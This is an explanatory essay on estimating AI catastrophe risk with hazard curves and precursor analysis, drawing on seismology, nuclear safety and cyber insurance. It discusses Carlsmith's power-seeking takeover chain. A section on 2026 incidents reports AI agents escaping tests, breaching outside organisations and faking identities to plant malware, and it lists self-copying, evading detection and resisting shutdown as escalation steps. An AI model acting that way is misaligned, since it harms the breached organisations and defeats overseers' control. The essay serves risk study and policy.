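They first estimated the damage attackers would do without AI, using past attack rates, case studies and figures from security companies and police. An outside expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, experts looked at a hacking task from a standard test and judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. If AI raised all four factors by half, the damage in the invented example would rise about fivefold, to $506 million. If it doubled them all, the damage would rise sixteenfold. Modest disagreements about each factor therefore lead to large disagreements about the total damage.

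Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts assessed only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small companies, because even that one required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

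For two kinds of attack, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage. This was partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. That part of the reduction reflects a flaw in the method rather than anything about hackers. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

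Their models also do not produce a hazard curve, because they estimate average yearly damage. An average of $100 million a year could come from fifty $2 million losses every year or from one $10 billion loss a century. The wide spread the researchers show around each average represents the experts' uncertainty about that average, not how much the damage would vary from one attack to another.

Estimates for biological attacks come closer to giving points on a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%, and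 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used case studies, expert judgment and comparisons with similar events to assess lone attackers. He estimated that AI help could raise the yearly chance that one of them starts an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

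The two studies roughly agree, with fivefold and nearly sevenfold increases, but both rely on judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because there are so few precedents. The survey's figures also cover only one level of severity. If the same experts had given probabilities for a million and ten million deaths, readers could have seen how quickly the experts thought the probability falls as the death toll rises.

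### Scoring many scenarios

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all the pathways at once, starting from a method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Meltdowns are too rare to count, but pumps and valves fail often enough to measure, so engineers calculate how often those failures would combine to cause a meltdown. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, and to write out how each could lead to harm.

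The assessors then estimate the probability of each step. A simple version is:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, the scenario would have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Tests can inform the estimates for some of the steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about how often attackers would. But estimates of how harm would spread through a society rest mostly on judgment. To avoid false precision, assessors place each scenario in one of nine bands of likelihood and one of six levels of severity. The lowest band is below one in a trillion, and the highest level of severity is a global catastrophe. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

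The main result is the highest risk level of any scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios could not dilute a severe one, which is a good reason not to take an average. But seismologists add the rates from all sources, because many small chances can add up to a large one. If a system has a hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%, while the maximum for any single scenario is still 1 in 1,000.

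An analyst could get a rough curve from the same assessment, because it also includes the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. She would have to remove overlapping scenarios first. The rates would probably still be too high, because assessors who disagree even after discussion must keep the highest estimate.

### Carlsmith's chain

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied the same kind of multiplication to a single pathway in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument for a takeover by AI into six steps and gave each a probability of happening by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

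| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
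| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgments, and the overall estimate is sensitive to small changes in them. Lowering each by ten percentage points would make it 1.6%, and raising each by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) would make it 12.7%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

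Two readers with totals of 1% and 20% can use the chain to find where they disagree. They can compare their six numbers and may find that they differ mainly on the third. But the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe, so 5% is not an estimate of all the danger from AI. Each step's probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the first four had happened, the world would already have failed to contain systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, and a reader should estimate the fifth step for that world rather than today's.

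Carlsmith's chain gives two points on a severity curve: 14% for more than $1 trillion of damage and 5.4% for the permanent loss of human power. Converting them to constant yearly rates would be misleading. The danger depends on systems that did not exist when he wrote, so it could not be the same in every year to 2070.

### How fast does frequency fall with severity?

The Gutenberg-Richter law lets seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes from small ones. An equivalent law for AI harms would be:

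rate above x = rate above x₀ × (x / x₀)^(−α)

Here x₀ is a severity that happens often enough to count, and α is the tail exponent. A larger α means that severe events are rarer. Suppose that 100 AI incidents a year cause more than $1 million of damage, and the analyst wants the rate above $1 trillion, a million times larger:

| Tail exponent | Yearly rate above $1 trillion | Average wait | Expected loss from each tenfold range of sizes, compared with the range below |
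|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.006 | 160 years | twice as large |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | the same |
| 1.3 | 0.0000016 | 630,000 years | half as large |

All three rows start from the same 100 incidents a year, but the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 4,000. An exponent estimated from 100 incidents has a standard error of about 0.1 if its true value is near 1. An error of that size changes the answer by a factor of four over a millionfold extrapolation.

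The exponent also matters to insurers. If it is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected loss, however many small ones there are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that with a heavy enough tail, an insurer that sells more policies takes on catastrophe exposure faster than it collects premiums to cover it.

Published attempts to fit such a law to AI incidents are hard to find, and the available records would make fitting one difficult. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a large loss than a small one. Suppose the true exponent is 1, so that 100 incidents a year exceed $1 million and ten of those exceed $10 million. If the database includes all ten of the larger incidents but only 27 of the 90 smaller ones, the exponent will appear to be 0.57. An analyst would then calculate a rate of 0.014 a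 year above $1 trillion, about 140 times the true rate.

Seismologists avoid this error by fitting the law only above the size at which their catalogue is complete. Nobody knows what that size is for AI incidents, and companies may hide large losses as well as small ones. Murray and colleagues note that in cybercrime, attackers rarely reveal their failures, victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and nobody can report an attack that went undetected. Requiring companies to report every incident above a fixed size would help more than collecting more news stories.

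Insurance claims are a better source, because a company that wants to be paid has to report its loss. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied claims for cyberattacks and computer failures from 2020 to 2024. Most were not AI incidents, but they involved some of the same systems and attackers. The researchers used a language model to group more than 5,000 claims into about 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. Because the claims did not show the full economic losses, they measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

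The sizes were consistent with a power law with an exponent of 0.74, so events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare. But two other curves that fall faster at the extreme end fitted slightly better, and the data were not enough to determine which curve was right. The three curves give similar estimates within the range of the data but very different ones for larger events.

Henderson and colleagues extended the first curve anyway to get a worst case. They estimated that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data, which they equate with a loss of about $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average. The standard deviation was 621 years, three times the estimate.

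Even the 206 years may understate the risk that the calculation implies, because it is an average of waiting times from thousands of fits. If half the fits gave a wait of 20 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average rate would be 0.026 a year, or once in 38 years. An insurer who wants the chance of such a loss next year needs the average rate.

The researchers also compared their curve with history. The curve implies one event ten times as large as the largest in their data every 28 years, but by one way of valuing the losses, there have been nine such events since 1998. The researchers point out that 82% of the losses from major cyber events since 1998 came before 2005, and that if the reference event is valued slightly higher, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large. This is a reasonable defence of the curve for the 2020s, but it also means that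 the rate of large cyber events changed greatly within a single generation.

### No reference class and no theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a hazard curve for AI can't be extended to extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by personal judgment. Induction needs a reference class, which is a set of past events similar enough to the one being forecast. Car insurers have a good one, and their estimates might vary by only 20% depending on which drivers they include. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build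 superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

AI forecasters also lack a theory to work from. Astronomers have both a record of small asteroid impacts and a physical model for estimating how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if that worked, it would not show whether people could control the system.

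One reply is that we need a reference class only for each step that leads to the event, not for the whole event, as in seismic hazard analysis. The ransomware model meets that condition, because criminals have carried out each of its steps many times. The later steps in Carlsmith's chain have never happened, so splitting the event into steps reduces the problem to those steps but doesn't remove it.

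Another reply is that a law can be useful before anyone can explain it. Seismologists used the Gutenberg-Richter law for decades without an agreed explanation, because it held in one region after another and so gave them reason to trust it in new ones. AI analysts have no such experience yet, although they could start to gain it by studying small harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can give the probability that it is wrong. Suppose a model estimates the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of it depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess. Seismologists face this problem too, as the failed Parkfield forecast showed, but they have more chances to find out that a model is wrong.

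Narayanan and Kapoor concede that having a reference class is a matter of degree, which is a reason to draw part of a hazard curve. Past cyberattacks are a fair guide to slightly larger ones, a poor guide to an attack that shuts down a continent's power, and almost no guide to extinction.

### Changing technology and deliberate attackers

AI systems change within months, much faster than faults do. Murray and colleagues measured the effect of "current" AI using models from 2025, which newer ones have already overtaken. They anticipated this by linking each estimate to what an AI system can do rather than to a date, so an analyst can test a new system and look up the matching estimate. This stops working once systems can solve every task in the test, because their scores no longer show which one is more dangerous.

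Attackers make the hazard harder to estimate because, unlike earthquakes, they seek out the weakest target. If a company secures nine of its ten entry points, attackers may all move to the tenth, so the danger can fall by much less than nine-tenths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers keep adapting to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete.

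This doesn't rule out a curve, since researchers have found power laws in the sizes of wars and terrorist attacks, where people also choose their targets. But it does mean the curve would be valid only for a short time. An analyst could make one-year forecasts of AI-enabled fraud, as the USGS did for earthquakes caused by wastewater injection.

### Shared causes

The same AI model may run in thousands of companies, so one flaw can cause many failures at once. Suppose a developer relies on five safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all of them, such as a thief copying the model and removing its safeguards. The chance that all five fail rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher.

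Shared causes affect the curve even when each pathway's rate is correct. If one flaw causes three losses of $400 billion on the same day, the total is $1.2 trillion. An analyst who treats them as separate events will plot three losses of $400 billion instead of one of $1.2 trillion. Seismologists make a similar mistake when they leave out large triggered earthquakes.

Analysts can include a shared cause, but only if they know about it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which others, to decide how much cyber risk from AI is acceptable. In such a network, one stolen model can raise the chance of failure at many points, but analysts still have to estimate how often attempts to steal a model succeed.

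### When large events differ in kind

An AI catastrophe may not be a larger version of a chatbot error in the way that a large earthquake is much like a small one that kept going. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested the comparison on a small scale by applying the Gutenberg-Richter law to wrong answers from 21 language models. Wang gave each model 10,000 factual questions and had other language models grade the errors from 0.5 for a slight imprecision to 4 for a confident invention. Human raters checked a sample.

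No model's errors followed a clean power law, and the law performed even worse when Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Errors became rarer with increasing severity at about the same rate on both sets of questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An analyst who estimates AI harms from routine use and applies the result to harder, more dangerous tasks could likewise underestimate the harms.

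The severe errors also differed in kind. In the human-rated sample, failures to recall a fact correctly made up 71% of the mildest errors but only 14% of the most severe, while fabrications rose from none to 39%. Some of that shift follows from the definition of severity, because the scale reserves its top grades for fabrication. The scale is also short, and it grades wrong answers rather than measuring deaths or dollars, so the failed prediction is better evidence against extrapolating.

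Carlsmith's chain implies an even sharper break. He estimates that 40% of the cases that pass $1 trillion in damage go on to end human control permanently, whereas on the cyber insurance curve only 18% of events above $1 trillion would reach $10 trillion. If Carlsmith is right that a system which gains enough power can go on to take the rest, small incidents provide little evidence of how often that happens. If people respond to a growing disaster by shutting systems down, the curve could instead fall faster than a power law. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the destructive NotPetya computer attack in 2017, when companies that had heard of it switched off their computers before it reached them.

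An analyst can put both possibilities on a logic tree, as seismologists do when they disagree about the largest earthquakes on a fault. But seismologists can sometimes dig trenches across the fault to date its past earthquakes. No equivalent evidence exists for a loss of control, so the weights on the branches would be opinions.

### What a partial curve can do

An analyst could still draw a useful curve for harms that resemble past ones, such as fraud, ransomware and failures of widely used software. It might start at $1 million and stop at about ten times the largest loss on record. If she knows the exponent to within 0.1, extending the curve ten times beyond the data adds an error of about 26%, provided the power law still holds there. The rest of the graph should stay blank, because a line extended to extinction would look as well supported as the part based on data.

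The curve would help in choosing safeguards, even if its absolute rates were wrong. A safeguard that stops half the attacks of every size halves the whole curve, whatever its exponent. One that stops only amateur attackers may remove most incidents but hardly change the rate of the largest. A company choosing between them needs to know which sizes of attack each one stops, and it can study that without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

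Building the curve also helps researchers see which data would most improve it. In the ransomware model, the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of completing each step of an attack. Better records of criminal groups and losses would therefore probably narrow the estimates more than another hacking test would.

A regulator could also redraw the curve every year and track its slope. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest losses are growing. Suppose the number of incidents above $1 million falls from 100 a year to 50, but the tail exponent falls from 1 to 0.7. Losses above $1 billion would then go from one every ten years to one every two and a half years. A regulator who counted only incidents would think AI had become safer.

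## What does a record without catastrophes show?

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and AI has not killed a tenth of humanity or anything close to it. This record is the only direct data an analyst has on events of that size. It is evidence against high estimates of the danger, and she can calculate how strong it is.

### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with a complication they have never seen. If each operation independently has a probability p of causing it, the chance of n operations without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, a statistician sets that chance to 5%:

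(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the upper bound on a complication's probability at about 3% after 100 operations without it. If the true probability were above 3%, a surgeon would have less than a one in 20 chance of such a clean record, but 3% isn't an estimate of the risk itself. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise doctors to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero, but limit it to more than 30 patients.

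After four years without an AI catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. Four trials are too few to treat 0.75 as a yearly probability, but it works as a rate, because a rate of 0.75 a year gives a 5% chance of four years without a catastrophe. The same rate gives a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in any year. The record is therefore strong evidence only against forecasts that a catastrophe was more likely than not every year. A constant 10% chance per decade is a rate of 0.0105 a year, about seventy times lower than the bound.

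Seismologists can lengthen a short record with geological evidence of earlier quiet periods, but AI has no earlier periods to study.

Analysts can also misuse the rule by combining bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If an analyst lists ten pathways to catastrophe and adds up their bounds of 0.75 catastrophes a year each, she gets 7.5 a year. But the same four years without a catastrophe give a bound of 0.75 a year for all ten pathways together.

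### Updating on quiet years

An analyst can also use the quiet years to compare two views by Bayesian updating, as the onlooker did with Anna's and Ben's forecasts. The probability of four quiet years was 0.9^0.4, or 0.96, if the chance of catastrophe was a constant 10% per decade, and almost 1 if it was close to zero. The odds of the 10% view are therefore multiplied by 0.96, so an onlooker who began by giving that view a 50% probability should now give it 49%.

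| Constant hazard | Rate per year | Probability of four quiet years | Quiet years needed for evidence of 20 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per decade | 0.0105 | 0.96 | 284 |
| 50% per decade | 0.069 | 0.76 | 43 |
| 90% per decade | 0.23 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 50% per year | 0.69 | 0.06 | just over 4 |

The last column compares each view with a hazard near zero. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is considerable evidence against the view that AI would almost certainly cause one within a few years, but almost no evidence against a 10% chance per decade.

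To calculate a probability of catastrophe, the analyst also needs a prior, the set of probabilities she starts with. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without an event, this gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next trial. After four quiet years, the chance of a catastrophe next year would be one in six.

Laplace's rule is meant to express ignorance, but it starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. A third analyst might start as though she had already seen one catastrophe in 1,000 years. These are their results:

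| Prior | Chance per year at the start | Chance next year, after four quiet years | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| One catastrophe in 1,000 years | 0.1% | just under 0.1% | 1% |

All three analysts used the same data, so the differences come entirely from their priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never happened. It recommends building the prior from all the available information because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI, that information consists of tests, smaller incidents and arguments about how a catastrophe could happen, and people who disagree about these will still disagree after four years without one.

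### Conversations instead of years

Counting chatbot conversations instead of years gives a much larger sample, but it does not lower the bound on catastrophes per year. If people have had a trillion conversations in the four years, the rule of three puts a bound of three in a trillion on the chance that any one conversation causes a catastrophe. At 250 billion conversations a year, that comes to 0.75 catastrophes a year, the same bound as counting years gives. If people have a trillion conversations next year alone, the bound for that year rises to 3.

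Counting conversations gives a tighter bound only when the question is narrower. A company planning another million conversations could put a bound of three in a million on the chance that they cause a catastrophe. This bound is valid only if the past conversations are independent of one another and similar to the future ones.

Conversations with the same AI model are not independent, because the model's flaws can affect all of them. Suppose some versions of a model have a dangerous flaw that would show up within a few million conversations, and people have used 20 versions that much without finding it. The upper bound on the chance that the next version has the flaw is about 14%, and more conversations with the first 20 would not lower it.

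Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they pool the records of different reactors. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues count five accidents with serious core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000. Three of those were at Fukushima, where one earthquake and tsunami struck all the reactors. Counting those three as one accident would lower the rate to one per 5,000. Some critics think reactors differ too much for pooling to make sense, but Wheatley and colleagues reply that most belong to the same generation, come from a limited number of manufacturers and face similar dangers.

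That reply is harder to make for AI. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, could spend a million hours tidying spreadsheets and reveal little about what it would do with control of a power grid. Agent-hours would be a useful unit if companies recorded them separately for each kind of task, level of access and model version.

### When the danger is rising

The calculations so far assume a constant hazard, but many people worried about AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. If the hazard doubles every year and the chance of catastrophe in the coming year is 10%, the combined hazard of the past four years was slightly less than the coming year's. The chance of four years without a catastrophe was then 91%, compared with 66% if the hazard had been a constant 10% a year. The record is therefore weaker evidence against a rising hazard than against a constant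 one that is equally high today.

In the extreme case, a catastrophe requires an ability that no AI system has had yet. There would then have been no catastrophes so far, however dangerous that ability turns out to be, so their absence is no evidence about the danger. This argument is legitimate, but a forecaster could use it to explain away any number of years without a catastrophe. A forecaster who relies on it should name the ability and estimate how high the hazard will be once a system has it.

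### Near misses at nuclear plants

Regulators can learn more from accidents that almost happened. In 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to study accident precursors, which are events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core if something else had also gone wrong. Precursor analysts ask how close each event came to becoming an accident, rather than extrapolating from small events to large ones as the severity law does.

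Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside electricity, but the backup generators start and nobody is harmed. An analyst places the event on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. She might estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the generators would have failed, and a 1 in 10 chance that the staff would then have failed to restore power in time. Multiplying these gives a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 1,000.

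She then adds up the precursors' probabilities and divides by the number of reactor-years. Five such storms in 100 reactor-years would give 0.005/100, or one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. The rule of three, using only the absence of accidents, could only have put an upper bound of 3% a year on the rate.

According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the programme's analysts examined about 19,400 reports for its first study and found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. From these they estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Their estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about fourteen times lower, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures.

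The number of near misses is a poor measure of danger because some come much closer to disaster than others. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally sets the threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and calls an event "significant" at one in 1,000. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

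The method depends on good reporting and on a good model of how accidents happen. American law requires plants to report safety failures, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". But Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies disclosed several possible precursors in the summer of 2026. Mousicos (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's had breached three other organisations. In August, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further escapes from tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that in one of these,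 an agent faked identities to plant malicious software.

These incidents show that AI agents can get out of a test and into an outside organisation's systems. Anyone who had given that step a very low probability should raise their estimate. In a chain of steps like Carlsmith's, doing so also raises the probability of the whole chain, if the later steps stay as likely as before.

To turn the incidents into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would need to know how likely each breach was to lead to one. The agent might first have had to avoid detection, copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and resist attempts to shut it down. No one has reliable failure rates for the safeguards against these steps. If experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million for each of the four breached organisations, the total is about four in a million. At one in 1,000 each, it is about four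 in 1,000. This thousandfold difference comes from the experts' guesses, and the incidents do little to narrow it.

None of the four breaches led to a catastrophe, which is somewhat reassuring but proves little. Under the exact version of the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per breach is still 53%. The breaches may not count as four independent trials, since a single flaw in Anthropic's models or tests could have caused three of them.

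An analyst would also need to know how many test runs took place without an escape to calculate how often escapes happen. More disclosures in one year may mean only that companies looked harder or became more willing to report. Sattison similarly warns against reading overall trends into the nuclear reports because the NRC repeatedly changed its models and its criteria for selecting events.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. To analyse precursors, regulators would need to know how many tests were run, what access each agent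 had, and which safeguards failed and which worked. Companies could then stage escapes to measure how often their monitors detect one and how long staff take to stop it. Those tests would replace some guesses with measurements, although a real escape might not resemble a staged one.

### Would anyone be left to notice?

A quiet record might also mislead people because they can only look back on a history they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the chance of events that could have wiped them out.

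They use the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Picture 200 planets like Earth. About 100 have the eruption, and people survive on ten of those. People also survive on the 100 planets without one. Of the 110 planets with anyone left to study the past, only ten have had an eruption, which is one in 11. The true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times higher. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, this ratio is:

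(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They used data on when planets formed to avoid this problem, and calculated that such disasters sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

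The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors tend to have had unusually few eruptions, but argues that their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11, and each eruption leaves a 10% chance of survival. People look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Among worlds that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is one in two, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. However, a world is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is one in 11. The two effects together favour the lower chance by about 72 to one, the same ratio an analyst would get by counting eruptions and ignoring survival.

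Thomas also imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where nothing threatens her. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, while Jack could not have lived to see it. Both know that Earth has survived and how many eruptions it has had. Jill can clearly use that record to estimate the chance of another eruption. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same estimate, even though he could not have seen a different outcome, because he has the same evidence about volcanoes.

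This reply is persuasive, though Thomas acknowledges that it depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute hardly matters yet for AI. If Thomas is right, four years without a catastrophe multiply the odds that the extinction risk is 10% per decade by 0.96, which is close to the 1 they would be multiplied by if those years were not evidence at all.

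The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that humanity would certainly survive. Q is then 1, so the ratio is also 1, whatever the value of P. If AI had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would know about it. The absence of such an event is therefore ordinary evidence, and the fact that only survivors can look back is no reason to dismiss it.

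## How are seismic hazard forecasts tested when the events that matter are rare?

Suppose one hazard map gives a town a 10% chance of shaking above 0.3 g in 50 years, and a rival map gives it 1%. Years without such shaking favour the rival, but it would take about 1,600 of them to favour it by twenty to one. Seismologists can't wait that long, so they test forecasts of smaller earthquakes, combine the records of many towns, and look for rocks and lake beds that strong shaking would have disturbed.

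### Next-day forecasts in California

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability is an international group of scientists who run prospective tests of earthquake forecasts. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Collaboratory tested models in California. Research groups submitted their code to a testing centre, which installed it, checked it and ran it every day without their involvement, so nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the earthquakes.

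Each midnight, the models forecast the next 24 hours. They divided the region into 7,682 cells, each roughly 10 kilometres across, and gave the expected number of earthquakes in each cell at each magnitude. Most combined a map of long-term rates with rules for how one earthquake triggers others and how quickly aftershocks die away. The models could use every earthquake up to midnight, but nearly all kept the same settings throughout.

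Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more struck the region. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, published the results in August 2026. They concentrated on the 21 models that forecast earthquakes from magnitude 3.95 upwards:

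| What they tested | Models consistent with the earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Total number, if earthquakes are independent | 2 of 21 |
| Total number, if earthquakes cluster | 20 of 21 |
| Places | 15 of 21 |
| Magnitudes | 20 of 21 |

Some models failed on location because they spread the probability over too wide an area, and others because they concentrated it in a few cells and gave too little to the rest. The one model that failed on magnitude had forecast more earthquakes between magnitude 6 and 7 than the others did, but no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck the part of the region it covered during the test.

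The two results for the total number of earthquakes differ so much because the models give only an expected number, and the testers have to supply the spread around it. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. One model forecast 678 earthquakes, which gives a 95% range of about 627 to 729. The actual number was 579, so the model failed the test.

But in a Poisson process, earthquakes are independent. In reality, a single large one can set off dozens more within days, so real totals vary much more than the Poisson range. The negative binomial distribution lets testers set the variance separately from the mean, and Bayona and colleagues estimated that variance from California's past earthquakes. The wider range included 579, so the same forecast passed.

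The negative binomial test is fairer because earthquakes cluster, but it is easier to pass. One model missed the actual total by about 44% and still passed, because passing means only that the total did not contradict the forecast. Someone who needs accuracy learns more from the fact that nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the actual total.

### The days of the main shocks

Every model running at the time forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began. One sequence included the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, the largest in the region since 1992. Another was a 2012 swarm at Brawley, which produced nine earthquakes above the magnitude threshold on its first day.

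These misses were partly unavoidable. A model that ran at midnight could not include the aftershocks of an earthquake that struck at noon. Judging forecasts only on the days that turned out to be busiest also makes any forecast look too low, just as a correct 10% forecast of rain looks too low on every wet day. But people most need warnings on those days, and unless an area was already very active, the models gave a large earthquake there a low probability until it happened.

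The models did better once a sequence was under way. In the two weeks after three of the four main events, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts. After El Mayor–Cucapah, they continued to forecast too few earthquakes for the first two days. By contrast, the magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake in 2014 surprisingly set off no aftershocks above the threshold.

A model could pass all these tests and still forecast no better than a fixed map of average rates. Bayona and colleagues therefore compared each model with such a map, using a form of the logarithmic score. From January 2009 to September 2010, the best two models scored about 5.85 units higher than the map for each cell in which an earthquake struck. This means the probability they gave the observed pattern was higher than the map's by a factor of roughly 350 per active cell. In the months around the Brawley swarm, the best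 models had no statistically significant advantage over the map.

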